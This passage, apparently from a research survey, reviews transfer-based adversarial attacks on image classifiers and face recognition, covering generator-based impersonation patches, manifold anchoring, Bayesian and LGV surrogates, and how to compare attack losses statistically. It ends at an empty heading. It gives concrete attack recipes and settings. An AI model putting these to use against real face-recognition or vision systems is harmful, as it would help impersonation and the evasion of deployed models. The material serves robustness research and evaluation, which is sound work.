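Xiao and colleagues want a manifold that has enough capacity to contain images that fool the surrogate, but is regular enough that other models respond to them similarly. They varied both properties in impersonation attacks with ArcFace as the surrogate. In StyleGAN2, an attack can adjust the initial latent vector, the style vector that the network computes from it to control every layer, or the noise that adds fine detail. The attack can also give each layer its own style vector, which allows many more images.

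| What the attack adjusts | ArcFace (white-box) | CosFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 20.8% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| Initial latent vector | 41.8% | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| One style vector | 95.8% | 47.8% | 38.3% |
| One style vector per layer | 100% | 57.5% | 46.3% |
| Style vectors per layer and noise | 100% | 58.3% | 46.3% |
| The same, in a generator trained on cars | 98.5% | 9.5% | 10.8% |
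| The same, in a generator with random weights | 26.3% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The car generator is the most informative control. It has the same architecture as the face generator and nearly the same white-box success, but its attacks transfer far less well. For attacks to transfer well, the manifold must therefore contain features that the victim model uses for its task, as well as having fewer dimensions than pixel space.

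The low rates for the initial latent vector may be partly due to a short search. The attack takes 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.01, which moves each number in the vector by only about 1 in total. A longer search might find successful patches that this one missed.

Experiments on ImageNet classifiers show more clearly what happens when the manifold is too narrow. Xiao and colleagues put a square patch in the centre of each image and aimed for a random target class, using a ResNet-101 as the surrogate. Their generator, BigGAN, produces pictures of a chosen class. The last three columns are averages over three victim models.

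| Side of the patch | White-box, pixels | White-box, generator | Victims, pixels | Victims, generator | Victims, unoptimised picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 pixels | 50.1% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 60 pixels | 89.9% | 11.0% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| 100 pixels | 100% | 52.4% | 0.4% | 8.6% | 1.9% |
| 120 pixels | 100% | 73.5% | 0.8% | 16.5% | 7.0% |

With the smallest patch, the generator-based attack almost never fools even the surrogate. As the patch grows, the pixel attack reaches 100% white-box success but still rarely transfers, while the generator-based attack transfers more often.

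On CIFAR-10, a patch covering 56% of the image had an average success rate of 99% with the generator and 33% with the pixel attack. But an unoptimised picture of the target class, pasted into the same area, succeeded 79% of the time. A classifier that labels an image by its main object has hardly made an error, so any test of generated patches needs an unoptimised picture as a control.

None of the latent spaces was wide enough to reduce transfer. Only the pixel attack provides evidence of overfitting in a wide search, since its transfer fell when its limit rose above about 40 levels. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) adds evidence about narrow searches by sampling adversarial images from the overlap between images that fool a classifier and a chosen distribution of permitted images. Transfer was fairly low but improved when the permitted distribution was wider.

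### The 2026 anchoring framework

Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, apply the idea to small perturbations of the whole image. They published this framework in September 2026, a month after their bilevel-minimax attack. They argue that ordinary attacks drift off the manifold into regions where decision boundaries differ between models. To counter this, the surrogate receives an anchored copy of the altered image, P(x + δ). Ideally, the anchored copy u minimises

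Ψ(u, x + δ) + R(u)

where Ψ measures how far u is from the altered image and R how far it is from the manifold, and u must stay within the perturbation budget. In practice, the attack does not solve this problem. Its default anchor shrinks the image to 90% of its size and enlarges it again, which removes some fine detail.

Like the bilevel-minimax attack, this one also learns a starting perturbation. The lower level looks for a perturbation δ that raises the surrogate's loss on the anchored image. The upper level looks for a start ξ from which the resulting perturbation also raises the average loss of three perturbed surrogates. These are copies of a briefly fine-tuned surrogate with Gaussian noise added to their weights. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.03, the attack works as follows:

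1. Take one sign step from ξ to raise the anchored loss. The step size is 1, so practically every pixel value lands at the edge of the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the three perturbed surrogates' average loss at that point, without the anchor.
3. Move ξ by 0.006 in the direction of this gradient's sign, after a correction for how far the lower-level problem is from being solved.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 twice, then take ten steps of 0.006 from the learned start, using the anchored loss.

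The correction in step 3 probably has little effect, because the average-loss gradient has a weight of 100 and only the sign of the total counts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the correction acts mainly where that gradient is weak or close to changing sign.

They tested the framework on 12 victim models, using 5,000 ImageNet images that the models had classified correctly. With a ResNet-50 as surrogate, it raised the average success rate over 16 combinations of attacks from 22.5% to 39.3%. With momentum alone, the average rose from 33.7% to 65.4% on six ordinary convolutional networks, from 13.2% to 30.3% on three adversarially trained ones, and from 13.0% to 24.4% on three transformers. The framework also helped with a VGG-19 as surrogate. Targeted transfer improved but never averaged above 2.8%, which is unsurprising because the attacks used ten steps and half the usual perturbation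 budget.

All attacks had the same pixel budget, so a larger limit cannot explain the gains. The framework needs fine-tuning and more computation per image, about 28 gradients instead of 10, but extra steps barely helped the plain attack in the same researchers' August experiments. The gains could still arise because the learned start leads the attack to use more of its budget on average, within the same limit.

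### Which anchors work

The ablations use the plain iterative attack with a ResNet-50 as surrogate. The rates are averages over the 12 victims.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain attack | 15.2% |
| Learned start, no anchor | 20.0% |
| Resizing anchor, no learned start | 20.2% |
| Learned start and a denoising network | 21.3% |
| Learned start and OFA-S, a compact diffusion model | 25.4% |
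| Learned start and removal of high frequencies | 25.9% |
| Learned start and reduced colour depth | 28.6% |
| Learned start and resizing | 28.6% |
| Learned start and Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 32.7% |
| Learned start and Tiny-SD, a smaller diffusion model | 33.1% |

The anchor and the learned start each add about 5 points on their own, but together they add 13. The ranking of the anchors only partly supports the manifold explanation. The two best anchors are diffusion models, which have learned what natural images look like. But a network trained to remove noise adds only 1.3 points to the learned start, while reducing the colour depth, which involves no model of natural images, adds 8.5. The compact diffusion model also does worse than resizing.

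Resizing may help because it transforms the input, as in older attacks. The gradient passes back through the resizing, which smooths it slightly whether or not the resized image is closer to a manifold of natural images. In the same experiments, random resizing without the framework averaged 31.7%, more than the plain attack with the full framework and the default anchor. Adding the framework to random resizing raised the average to 43.8%, so the two are not interchangeable.

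The finished image also does not have to lie near the manifold, because the attack returns x + δ rather than the anchored copy. In the face experiments, by contrast, the patch always comes from the generator. Liu and colleagues found that changes in the surrogate's features matched changes in the victims' features more closely with the anchor than without it. This is evidence that the perturbation transfers better, but it does not show that the perturbation followed the manifold.

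### Do models respond alike along the manifold?

A direct test would split perturbations into a part along the manifold and a part away from it, scale both to the same size and compare how well they transfer. Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues ran this test. The comparison between the face and car generators comes closest, but it shows the value of face-like features for face recognition, not that models generally agree along a manifold of natural images.

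In *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) start from nearly the opposite premise. They argue that no model can be expected to classify an image correctly once it leaves its class's distribution, so an untargeted attack should push the image out of that distribution and a targeted attack should move it into the target class's distribution. To find these directions, they fine-tune the surrogate until the gradient of its log-probability for a class, ∇ log p(y|x), matches the gradient of the log-density of that class's images, ∇ log p(x|y). An ordinary attack on the fine-tuned surrogate then moves the image out of one distribution or into another.

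Zhu and colleagues report improvements of up to 40% over the best earlier method, and their untargeted examples scored as further out of distribution than those of an ordinary attack. That score is weaker evidence than it seems, because it is computed from a classifier's logits. An attack that lowers the logits also lowers the score, whether or not the image is out of distribution.

Other work also links low density to transfer. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes a study in which examples from sparsely populated regions were more likely to transfer between models trained on the same dataset. *Investigating Deep Watermark Security* (2024) argues that a targeted attack should move towards a dense region of the target class, because moving towards a sparse region is not enough.

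These findings are partly compatible with the face experiments, because an image can leave the distribution of its own class and still lie on the manifold of all natural images, as a generated face does when it no longer resembles the original person. The two views largely agree on targeted attacks, since both favour features found in natural images of the target class. They differ on untargeted attacks that move into regions with no natural images.

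### A theory in which off-manifold examples transfer

Liu and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis of manifolds and transfer, but its conclusion goes against their premise. Chen and Liu (2023), in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, conclude that adversarial examples off the manifold play the larger role in transfer. Their model of a two-class classifier is a product:

f(x) = f_b(x) · φ(x), with φ(x) = (r − d(x, G)) / (r + d(x, G))

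The score f is the product of two factors, and its sign gives the class. The first factor, f_b, depends on which class's learned region is closer to the image x. The second depends on the distance d from x to G, the classifier's learned approximation of the manifold's shape. This second factor is 1 on G, falls to zero at distance r and is negative beyond that, which flips the predicted class. With f_b = 0.8 and r = 2, an image at distance 1 from G scores 0.27, while one at distance 3 scores −0.16 and is misclassified.

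If the surrogate and the victim share φ, their predictions change in the same places. Chen and Liu prove that the surrogate's adversarial examples then transfer for every image in the regions it has learned, even if it labels some of those regions wrongly. For classifiers whose φ protects the space directly above the learned regions, they also give conditions under which the surrogate's remaining examples do not transfer.

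The shape of the manifold determines whether such examples exist. Suppose it folds into parallel sheets 0.4 apart. No point between two sheets is more than 0.2 from the nearest one, so if r is 0.3, moving an image off an inner sheet never changes the answer. If r is 0.1, a small move is enough to change it. More generally, Chen and Liu show that every natural image has an off-manifold adversarial example if r is smaller than a constant that depends on how tightly the manifold curves and folds. They suggest that tight curvature is one reason transfer rates are hard to improve.

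The transfer theorem assumes much of what it is meant to explain, since two models with the same φ already share their off-manifold errors. It also assumes that the victim makes no errors on natural images and that the classes are well separated. When Chen and Liu approximate their classifiers with neural networks, they can prove only that the perturbation lowers the victim's confidence, not that it changes the label. The theory therefore shows that off-manifold perturbations can transfer, but not that on-manifold perturbations transfer less well in real networks.

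## Attacking a Bayesian surrogate

An attack can average the loss over many settings of the surrogate's weights, so that the altered image has to fool a family of models. Researchers often justify this with Bayesian statistics, but much of the benefit seems to have a simpler cause.

### A distribution over weights

Ordinary training ends with a single setting of the network's weights, w. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over all settings, called the posterior, which expresses how plausible each one is given the training data D:

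p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) · p(w)

The first factor is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the training labels. The second, the prior, describes which weights were plausible before training. Ordinary training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, finds the peak of a posterior with a Gaussian prior. A Bayesian network instead averages its predictions over the whole posterior:

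p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

A ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million weights, so nobody can compute this integral exactly. Researchers instead collect samples of w during training, or fit a Gaussian to the posterior and sample from it. They then average the predictions of the sampled networks.

The argument for using a posterior in transfer attacks comes from Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*. Suppose a tester knows the victim's architecture, training data and weight decay, but not its weights. Those weights depend on random starting values and the random order of training images, so to the tester they are a random draw. Gubri and colleagues argue that this draw approximately follows the posterior. If so, the best perturbation is the one that most reduces the true class's probability, averaged over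 the posterior.

The argument relies on experiments in which ordinary training found solutions roughly in proportion to their posterior probability, and Gubri and colleagues acknowledge that there is no definitive proof. It also assumes a known architecture. Otherwise, the tester would have to average over possible architectures too.

### Average probability and average loss

The attack works much like the basic one. At each step it draws M sets of weights, averages their gradients and takes a sign step, so as to maximise

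(1/M) Σᵢ L(x′, y, wᵢ), with each wᵢ drawn from p(w | D)

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, treat this as equivalent to minimising the average probability of the true class. The two are not equivalent when L is cross-entropy, because the average of several logarithms differs from the logarithm of an average. Suppose there are two classes and two sampled networks, and compare two perturbations:

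| True-class probabilities | Average probability | Loss of the average | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 3.51 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 1.61 |

The first perturbation fools only one network and the second fools both. Minimising the average probability would favour the second, but maximising the average loss favours the first, because the one badly fooled network contributes a loss of 6.91.

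The gradients differ in the same way. Average loss pushes down each network's true-class logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that network's probability for the true class. For the first perturbation, average loss therefore puts ten times as much weight on the network that is already fooled as on the one that resists. Average probability uses p(1 − p) instead, which puts 90 times as much weight on the network that resists. At the start of an attack, p is usually close to 1 for every network, so the two losses give nearly the same weights. The weights differ substantially only once some networks have been fooled.

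With a single network per step, the distinction disappears. The gradient of p is the gradient of the loss multiplied by −p, so lowering p and raising the loss give the same sign at every pixel. The shortcut probably weakens the attack little with several networks too. When Dong and colleagues attacked three models together, averaging probabilities transferred only slightly better than averaging losses.

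### Fine-tuning the surrogate

The simplest version of Li and colleagues' attack needs no further training. It assumes that the posterior is a Gaussian centered on a trained network's weights ŵ, with the same variance in every direction, N(ŵ, σ²I). It then samples a model by adding independent Gaussian noise to each weight. The three perturbed surrogates in the manifold-anchoring framework come from the same kind of Gaussian, and the 2025 bound for several surrogates also treats models as draws from a distribution over weights.

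Noise can make a network inaccurate, so Li and colleagues also fine-tune ŵ to make the networks around it perform well. Ideally, they would minimise the average training loss over the Gaussian. That would require many noisy networks for every batch of images, so they minimise the loss of the worst nearby network instead. The derivation is short:

1. Let g be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the weights. For a small change Δ, the loss at ŵ + Δ is approximately L(ŵ) + Δ · g.
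2. Among changes of length at most λ, the worst one points along the gradient: Δ* = λg/‖g‖.
3. Substituting this gives the objective L(ŵ) + λ‖g‖.
4. The gradient of this objective is g + HΔ*, where H is the matrix of second derivatives.
5. To avoid computing H, estimate HΔ* from the difference between the gradients at ŵ and at a point a short distance along Δ*.

In the ImageNet experiments, λ was 1 and the short distance was 0.1, so the fine-tuning follows ten times the gradient at the shifted point minus nine times the gradient at ŵ. The objective in step 3 has the same form as the gradient penalty of Ge and colleagues, but it penalises sensitivity to changes in the weights rather than in the image.

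The fine-tuning is less closely connected to the Gaussian than the derivation suggests. In millions of dimensions, nearly all draws from a Gaussian lie at about the same distance from its centre, σ times the square root of the number of dimensions. For a ResNet-50 and σ = 0.009, the value Li and colleagues used with this Gaussian, that distance is about 45. The fine-tuning covers only changes of length 1, so it does not include the networks that the attack later draws. It still seems to help them. On CIFAR-10, the least accurate of 100 sampled networks classified 90.6% of test images correctly before fine-tuning and 91.9% afterwards.

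The last refinement replaces the assumed Gaussian with one fitted to the training process. Stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian (SWAG) saves copies of the weights during fine-tuning, uses their average as the centre and estimates each weight's variance from its spread across the copies. The attack draws weights from this Gaussian with a little extra noise. SWAG can also estimate how weights vary together, but Li and colleagues found that this made little difference and left it out.

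### The 19-point gain

Li and colleagues tested the attack on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 surrogate, ten victim models and 5,000 images that the victims classified correctly. They ran the plain iterative attack for 50 steps with a budget of 8 levels, half the usual one. The average transfer rate was 27.7% for the plain attack, 72.3% for LGV (an earlier attack that also fine-tunes the surrogate) and 91.3% for the full Bayesian attack.

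The ablation adds one component at a time. The CIFAR-10 column averages results over six victims, with a ResNet-18 surrogate and a budget of 4 levels. Each of the other columns gives results for a single victim on ImageNet.

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set of weights | 43.1% | 39.2% | 29.2% | 15.6% |
| Noise on the weights | 57.4% | 66.7% | 55.6% | 31.0% |
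| Noise and fine-tuning | 79.0% | 93.5% | 90.2% | 51.0% |
| Noise, fine-tuning and SWAG | 83.4% | 97.7% | 97.1% | 73.2% |

Sampling from a network without fine-tuning helps a lot, and fine-tuning adds at least as much again on most victims. SWAG adds little where the rates are already high, but it adds 22 points on Inception-v3. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the fitted Gaussian better matches the distribution of victim weights. But the learning rate also changed, from 0.001 without SWAG to 0.05 with it. The gain in the last row could come from the higher learning rate or from averaging the saved weights, rather than from the shape of the Gaussian.

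The size of the lead over LGV also depends on the test. In a follow-up with a different set of victims, the same researchers gave LGV five networks per step, and the lead fell to 10.9 points. Rates from different papers are not directly comparable either. LGV's transfer rate on ResNet-152 was 85.5% in its original experiments, with a budget of only 4 levels, while Li and colleagues measured 80.4% with 8. The plain attack shows a similar discrepancy on that victim, 29.6% with 4 levels and 29.2% with 8, so the starting surrogates or step sizes probably differed.

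Results on adversarially trained victims varied widely. On a robust ResNet-50, the plain attack succeeded on 9.3% of images, LGV on 10.6% and the Bayesian attack on 11.0%. On a robust EfficientNet-B0, the rates were 9.5%, 39.1% and 67.1%.

Liu and colleagues report a much smaller gain for what appears to be the same attack, which they call MBA and use as a baseline for their own bilevel-minimax attack, which can also use a Bayesian surrogate. MBA raised the average over their ten victim models from 13.4% to 16.4%, and MobileNet alone accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. They ran MBA with an Inception-v3 as an additional model, so this was not an exact replication, but the result suggests that the gain depends heavily on the set-up.

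### Making the input random as well

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks*, extended the method to the image. Victims may preprocess the same image differently, so the attack adds random noise e to the input and maximises

(1/MS) Σᵢ Σⱼ L(x′ + eⱼ, y, wᵢ)

over M sets of weights and S noisy inputs. With both set to 5, each step averages 25 gradients. When the surrogate is not fine-tuned, the noise has a standard deviation of about 13 levels, so this part is essentially the noise averaging of Wu and colleagues.

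The new experiments used victim models that were harder to fool, including four vision transformers. Without fine-tuning, the average transfer rate was 20.5% for the plain attack, 28.0% with noise on the weights and 45.1% with noise on both weights and input. Fitting the input noise to the path of the attack, much as SWAG fits a Gaussian to the path of training, raised this to 56.4%, slightly more than the 56.1% of the original Bayesian attack, which fine-tunes its surrogate.

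With fine-tuning, the extended attack averaged 75.2%, 19.1 points above the original Bayesian attack. This gain is separate from the earlier one over LGV, which was also 19.1 points. Most of the improvement over the original attack came from victims on which it had done poorly. Transfer rose from 24.0% to 58.2% on the vision transformer ViT, but only from 97.1% to 99.1% on VGG-19. On CIFAR-10, the average rose by just 2.1 points.

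The fine-tuning now has two penalties, one for sensitivity to the weights and one for sensitivity to the input. Li and colleagues varied them separately, with sampling during the attack in every case:

| Penalties during fine-tuning | Ten ordinary victims | Five adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47.7% | 10.9% |
| Weights only | 55.6% | 11.3% |
| Input only | 74.3% | 14.1% |
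| Both | 75.2% | 13.3% |
| Input only, ten times as strong | 47.4% | 22.7% |

Almost all of the benefit comes from the input penalty. With it in place, the weight penalty, which the Bayesian derivation originally produced, adds less than a point. The input penalty trains the surrogate to keep its loss low at the worst nearby image. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this resembles adversarial training. At the standard setting the penalty is very mild. Spread evenly over the image, the change would shift each pixel value by about two-thirds of a level.

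This fits other results with slightly robust surrogates. In Jiang and Chen's experiments, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was a much better surrogate than an ordinary one. The surrogate that Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned to follow the density of each class averaged 62.0% on the same ten ordinary victims, higher than the original Bayesian attack. The drawback appears in the last row of the table, where a strong input penalty lowers transfer to ordinary victims by 27 points compared with the standard setting, while raising transfer to defended ones by about 9 points.

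### Sampling with cyclical Langevin dynamics

Gubri and colleagues' 2020 attack collects its samples during training. It uses cyclical stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, or cSGLD, which adds random noise to the weight updates so that the network keeps moving among plausible solutions instead of settling on one. Training proceeds in cycles:

1. Raise the learning rate so that the network leaves its current solution.
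2. Lower it gradually as the network approaches another good solution.
3. Add noise during the last few epochs and save the weights after each of them.

On ImageNet, five cycles of 45 epochs produced 15 sets of weights. The attack uses one set per step, in random order, so it computes no more gradients than an attack on a single network.

With a budget of 4 levels and ResNet-50s with different weights as surrogate and victim, cSGLD raised the transfer rate from 47.8% to 78.7%. Gubri and colleagues found that, for the iterative attack, an ordinary ensemble needs 4.3 independently trained networks to match cSGLD. At 130 epochs per network, the ensemble takes about 564 epochs to train, 2.5 times as many as the 225 for cSGLD.

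The method also worked when no surrogate shared the victim's architecture. With four other ImageNet architectures as surrogates, cSGLD reached 79.4% on EfficientNet-B0, compared with 49.7% for ordinary networks trained for the same number of epochs. On CIFAR-10, the gains were smaller under a per-pixel budget. Ordinary ensembles with four networks per architecture beat cSGLD on all five victims, by 14 points on VGG-19, but took four times as much training.

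Techniques that need less compute can also compete with cSGLD. Attacking a single ResNet-50 with random resizing and momentum transferred better than cSGLD alone to four of the five ImageNet victims. Combining cSGLD with both techniques worked best, reaching 94.0% on ResNet-50 and 60.9% on EfficientNet-B0.

### Collecting weights around a trained model

A simpler way to obtain varied networks is to keep training an ordinary trained one. In *LGV* (large geometric vicinity), Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-50 for ten more epochs at a constant, high learning rate, saving the weights four times per epoch. They then attacked one of the 40 resulting networks at each step of the attack. The high learning rate keeps the network from converging, so the saved weights are spread over a wide region.

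The following transfer rates are for a budget of 4 levels and 50 steps.

| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-201 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 45.3% | 17.5% | 5.3% |
| The same, with random noise on its weights | 60.6% | 22.9% | 6.6% |
| Average of the LGV weights | 84.9% | 44.2% | 12.2% |
| The average, with random noise | 90.2% | 49.9% | 13.5% |
| All 40 LGV networks | 95.4% | 69.3% | 25.3% |
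| All 40, with random resizing and momentum | 96.9% | 82.3% | 45.4% |

The average of the LGV weights is a single network, so attacking a variety of networks cannot explain why its adversarial images transfer better than the original network's. Gubri and colleagues attribute the improvement to flatness. They measured the largest curvature of the training loss with respect to the weights, which was 558 for the original network, 168 for a typical LGV network and 30 for the average. Adversarial images from LGV also lay on wider maxima of the surrogate's loss, which connects flatness with respect to the weights to flatness with respect to the image.

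Flatness alone is not enough for good transfer, since the LGV networks are flatter than the original but transfer less well when attacked individually. Attacking all 40 together transfers better to every victim than attacking the single network made by averaging their weights. It also beats attacking that averaged network with random noise added to its weights, by 16 points on average.

The directions in which the weights vary therefore matter. To test this, Gubri and colleagues subtracted the average of one network's LGV weights from each of those weights, then added the differences to the LGV average of another, independently trained network. Transfer was 8.6 points better than with random noise, but 7.5 points worse than with the second network's own differences. This suggests that separately trained networks share some of the useful directions.

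A first-order approximation helps explain why noise in the weights works at all. If e is a small random change to the weights, the gradient at the pixels becomes approximately

∇ₓL(x′, w + e) ≈ ∇ₓL(x′, w) + J · e

where J describes how the pixel gradient responds to each weight. Noise in the weights thus adds noise to the gradient, but only in patterns that the network itself can produce. Gubri and colleagues also added unstructured noise directly to the gradient, and that improved transfer at none of the strengths they tried.

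### Cost compared with an ordinary ensemble

For a tester who already has one trained ResNet-50, the additional training is roughly as follows.

| Surrogate | Additional training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble of five | 520 epochs |
| cSGLD | 225 epochs, from scratch |
| LGV | 10 epochs |
| Bayesian fine-tuning | 10 epochs, with two gradients per batch |
| Fine-tuning with random inputs | 10 epochs, with three gradients per batch |
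| Noise on the weights only | None |

All of these methods except the last need the training data or something close to it. Adding noise to the weights also makes the stored statistics in a network's normalisation layers inaccurate, so Gubri and colleagues updated them with an extra pass over 10% of the training data.

The attack can take much more computation than the training suggests. LGV and cSGLD compute one gradient per step, or 50 per image. The extended Bayesian attack averages 25 gradients at each step, so it needs 1,250 per image. It therefore used far more computation per image to beat the plain attack and most of its other rivals, although the plain attack probably would not have matched it even with more steps.

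Varying the weights of one architecture can improve transfer more than combining several architectures. In Li and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary ensemble of ResNet-50, Inception-v3, MobileNet and MNASNet averaged 46.6% over seven victims. Their fine-tuned ResNet-50 averaged 92.2% on the same victims, and adding a MobileNet fine-tuned the same way raised the average only to 93.1%. However, the ordinary ensemble had no fine-tuning, so part of the difference comes from better surrogates rather than a better way of combining them.

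### Bayesian inference or better surrogates?

LGV is a problem for the view that the posterior explains the gains, because a surrogate that represents the posterior more accurately should then transfer better. Averaging over a good approximation to the posterior should normally improve predictions, but LGV's high learning rate lowered the surrogate's accuracy on unaltered images from 76.1% to 70.8% and raised its test loss from 0.95 to 1.31. Although LGV approximates the posterior less faithfully than cSGLD and needs far less training, its success rate on a ResNet-50 victim was 95.4%, compared with 78.7% for cSGLD in the earlier paper. The two results used the same budget and number of steps but different test images.

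The comparison of training methods in the 2020 paper supports the same conclusion. Snapshot ensembles use the same kind of learning-rate cycles as cSGLD but save one network per cycle and add no noise, so they are not designed to sample the posterior. On ImageNet, snapshot ensembles, cSGLD and ordinary ensembles were all competitive. On CIFAR-10, another non-Bayesian method, fast geometric ensembling, did better than cSGLD once it had enough training. SWAG did well given how little computation it needs, but it trailed cSGLD and snapshot ensembles on ImageNet. Gubri and colleagues attribute this to SWAG staying near a single solution.

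The Bayesian attacks use the posterior loosely. In principle, the data and the prior determine its width, but Li and colleagues treat the width as a setting of the attack and plot transfer against it on CIFAR-10. They also found that modelling how weights vary together brought almost no benefit. Their strongest penalty applies to the input rather than the weights.

The Bayesian view is still useful because it gives a good reason to average over weights and correctly predicts that independently trained networks of the victim's architecture should make good surrogates. But smoothness and variety explain more of the results, including those of surrogates that approximate the posterior poorly. A decisive experiment would improve the approximation to the posterior while keeping the surrogate's smoothness and the spread of its samples fixed.

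A tester can therefore choose among these methods by their measured transfer and the compute they require. LGV is a simple starting point if the tester has the compute for ten epochs of fine-tuning. A mild input penalty seems to be the most useful addition, especially if the victim may be a transformer. Testing the claim that a surrogate transfers better because it is "more Bayesian" requires comparing it with LGV or snapshot ensembles at the same number of gradients per image.

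### Bayesian networks as victims

A Bayesian neural network can also be the model under attack. Carbone and colleagues argued in 2020 that such networks resist gradient-based attacks. In their theory, the loss gradients of individual networks cancel out when averaged over the true posterior. For example, if half of the sampled networks have a gradient of +1 at a pixel and the other half −1, the average is zero and gives an attack no direction to follow at that pixel, although the gradient of any single network would. The result holds in the limit of unlimited data and extremely large networks. The paper supports it with experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two datasets of small greyscale images.

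Gubri and colleagues tested whether cancellation explains the missing gradients. They counted a gradient as vanished if its length was below 10⁻⁸, both for individual networks and after averaging over 15 of them. The results are for a small fully connected network on MNIST. Variational inference, one of the methods Carbone and colleagues used, fits a Gaussian to the posterior by optimisation.

| Training method | Vanished in individual networks | Vanished after averaging |
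|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.6% | 92.1% |
| Variational inference | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| cSGLD | 11.2% | 11.3% |

Most of the gradients had vanished before any averaging, and they vanished just as often in ordinary networks, which are not considered robust. The likely cause is that the gradient of cross-entropy fades, which can make an attack fail even when a successful perturbation exists. On ImageNet, with variational inference, only 0.15% of gradients vanished for individual networks and 0.05% after averaging.

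The transfer results are also hard to reconcile with general cancellation. Li and colleagues' attack follows a gradient averaged over sampled weights, and it could hardly fool ten other models if that average contained no useful direction. This does not refute the theorem, which concerns the true posterior, because their Gaussians only roughly approximate it. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo comes closer, and many researchers regard it as the most faithful sampling method. But it is computationally demanding, and Gubri and colleagues found that it did not scale beyond small networks even on MNIST. The later paper *Attacking Bayes* directly disputes the claim of robustness and reports successful attacks even on networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

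A Bayesian victim's uncertainty does not reliably reveal adversarial examples. Gubri and colleagues cite earlier work that constructed adversarial examples on which Bayesian networks were highly confident and showed little uncertainty. To test such a victim with access to its weights, a tester should average gradients over several freshly sampled sets of weights at each step, and check how many gradients have vanished before averaging. If many have, a failed cross-entropy attack is weak evidence of robustness, and the tester should repeat it with a margin or rescaled loss.

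## Testing a loss fairly and counting its costs

Several gains in this literature shrank or disappeared when other researchers repeated the experiments under equal conditions. In 2021, for example, longer attacks reversed the ranking of the Poincaré loss and cross-entropy. *Back in Black* (Mahmood, Mahmood and colleagues, 2021) argues that success rates from different papers are comparable only if the papers make the same assumptions about the attacker. To find out whether a new loss is better, a tester therefore has to run it alongside the old one.

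### Comparing two losses

A fair comparison goes as follows:

1. Choose images that every victim classifies correctly without an attack. For targeted attacks, fix the target classes in advance and include some that the surrogate ranks near the bottom.
2. Give both losses the same surrogate weights, perturbation budget, step size, momentum formula and input transformations.
3. Tune both losses on a practice victim, trying the same number of settings for each.
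4. Record success at several points until neither loss improves any further, and plot it against the number of gradients rather than steps.
5. Save the altered images as ordinary image files before testing them.
6. Test them on victims whose architecture and training differ from the surrogate's.
7. Report success over all images and over those that fooled the surrogate.

Counting gradients matters because many attacks average gradients over several copies of the image at each step. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 23 untargeted attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images. With Inception-v3 as surrogate and ResNet-50 as victim, an attack that used 20 noisy copies per step succeeded on 68.6% of images. Random resizing succeeded on 65.4% with one copy and 76.5% with 20.

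No single number of steps suits every attack. In the same experiments, momentum attacks converged within 10 steps and sometimes transferred less well after that, while the other iterative attacks needed about 50. Targeted attacks with the logit loss can still improve after 100 steps. A curve of transfer success against the number of steps shows whether a loss is slow, has converged or has begun to overfit.

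Saving the images rounds every pixel value to a whole number. Wang and colleagues found that several studies had skipped this step and tested images that an ordinary image file cannot store.

The ranking of attacks can depend on the choice of victim models. Earlier work had mostly compared convolutional networks with one another. When *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) re-tested 12 attacks on 18 models of four types, the ranking changed, and no single adversarial example fooled all the popular models.

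### How large a difference has to be

If an attack succeeds on 40% of 1,000 images, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000), or 1.55 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 3 points either way. If two losses with success rates near 40% are tested on separate sets of 1,000 images, the interval for the difference between their rates extends about 4.3 points either way. Many tests on commercial services use only 100 images, which widens the interval for a single 40% rate to almost 10 points either way.

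A comparison on the same images can be much more precise. Suppose loss A succeeds on 400 of 1,000 images and loss B on 420. These totals are consistent with very different results for individual images:

| Number of images | Losses usually agree | Losses often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 370 | 250 |
| Only A succeeds | 30 | 150 |
| Only B succeeds | 50 | 170 |
| Neither succeeds | 550 | 430 |

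Only the images on which the losses disagree help decide which is better. If the losses were equally good, each would win about half of these images. A split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 would then occur about 3% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 170 to 150 almost 30% of the time. The 95% interval for B's advantage is 0.25 to 3.75 points in the first column and −1.5 to 5.5 in the second. Readers can't tell which case applies from a table of success rates, so a paper that claims a gain of two points should also give the number of disagreements.

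Adding victim models does not solve the problem, because 1,000 images tested on 12 victims are not 12,000 independent trials. Randomness in the attack also adds uncertainty. When Zhao, Zhang and colleagues ran their attacks five times on 1,000 images, 16 of the 23 attacks gave identical results each time, but the other seven had standard deviations of 0.1 to 1.3 points.

### What the 2026 benchmark found

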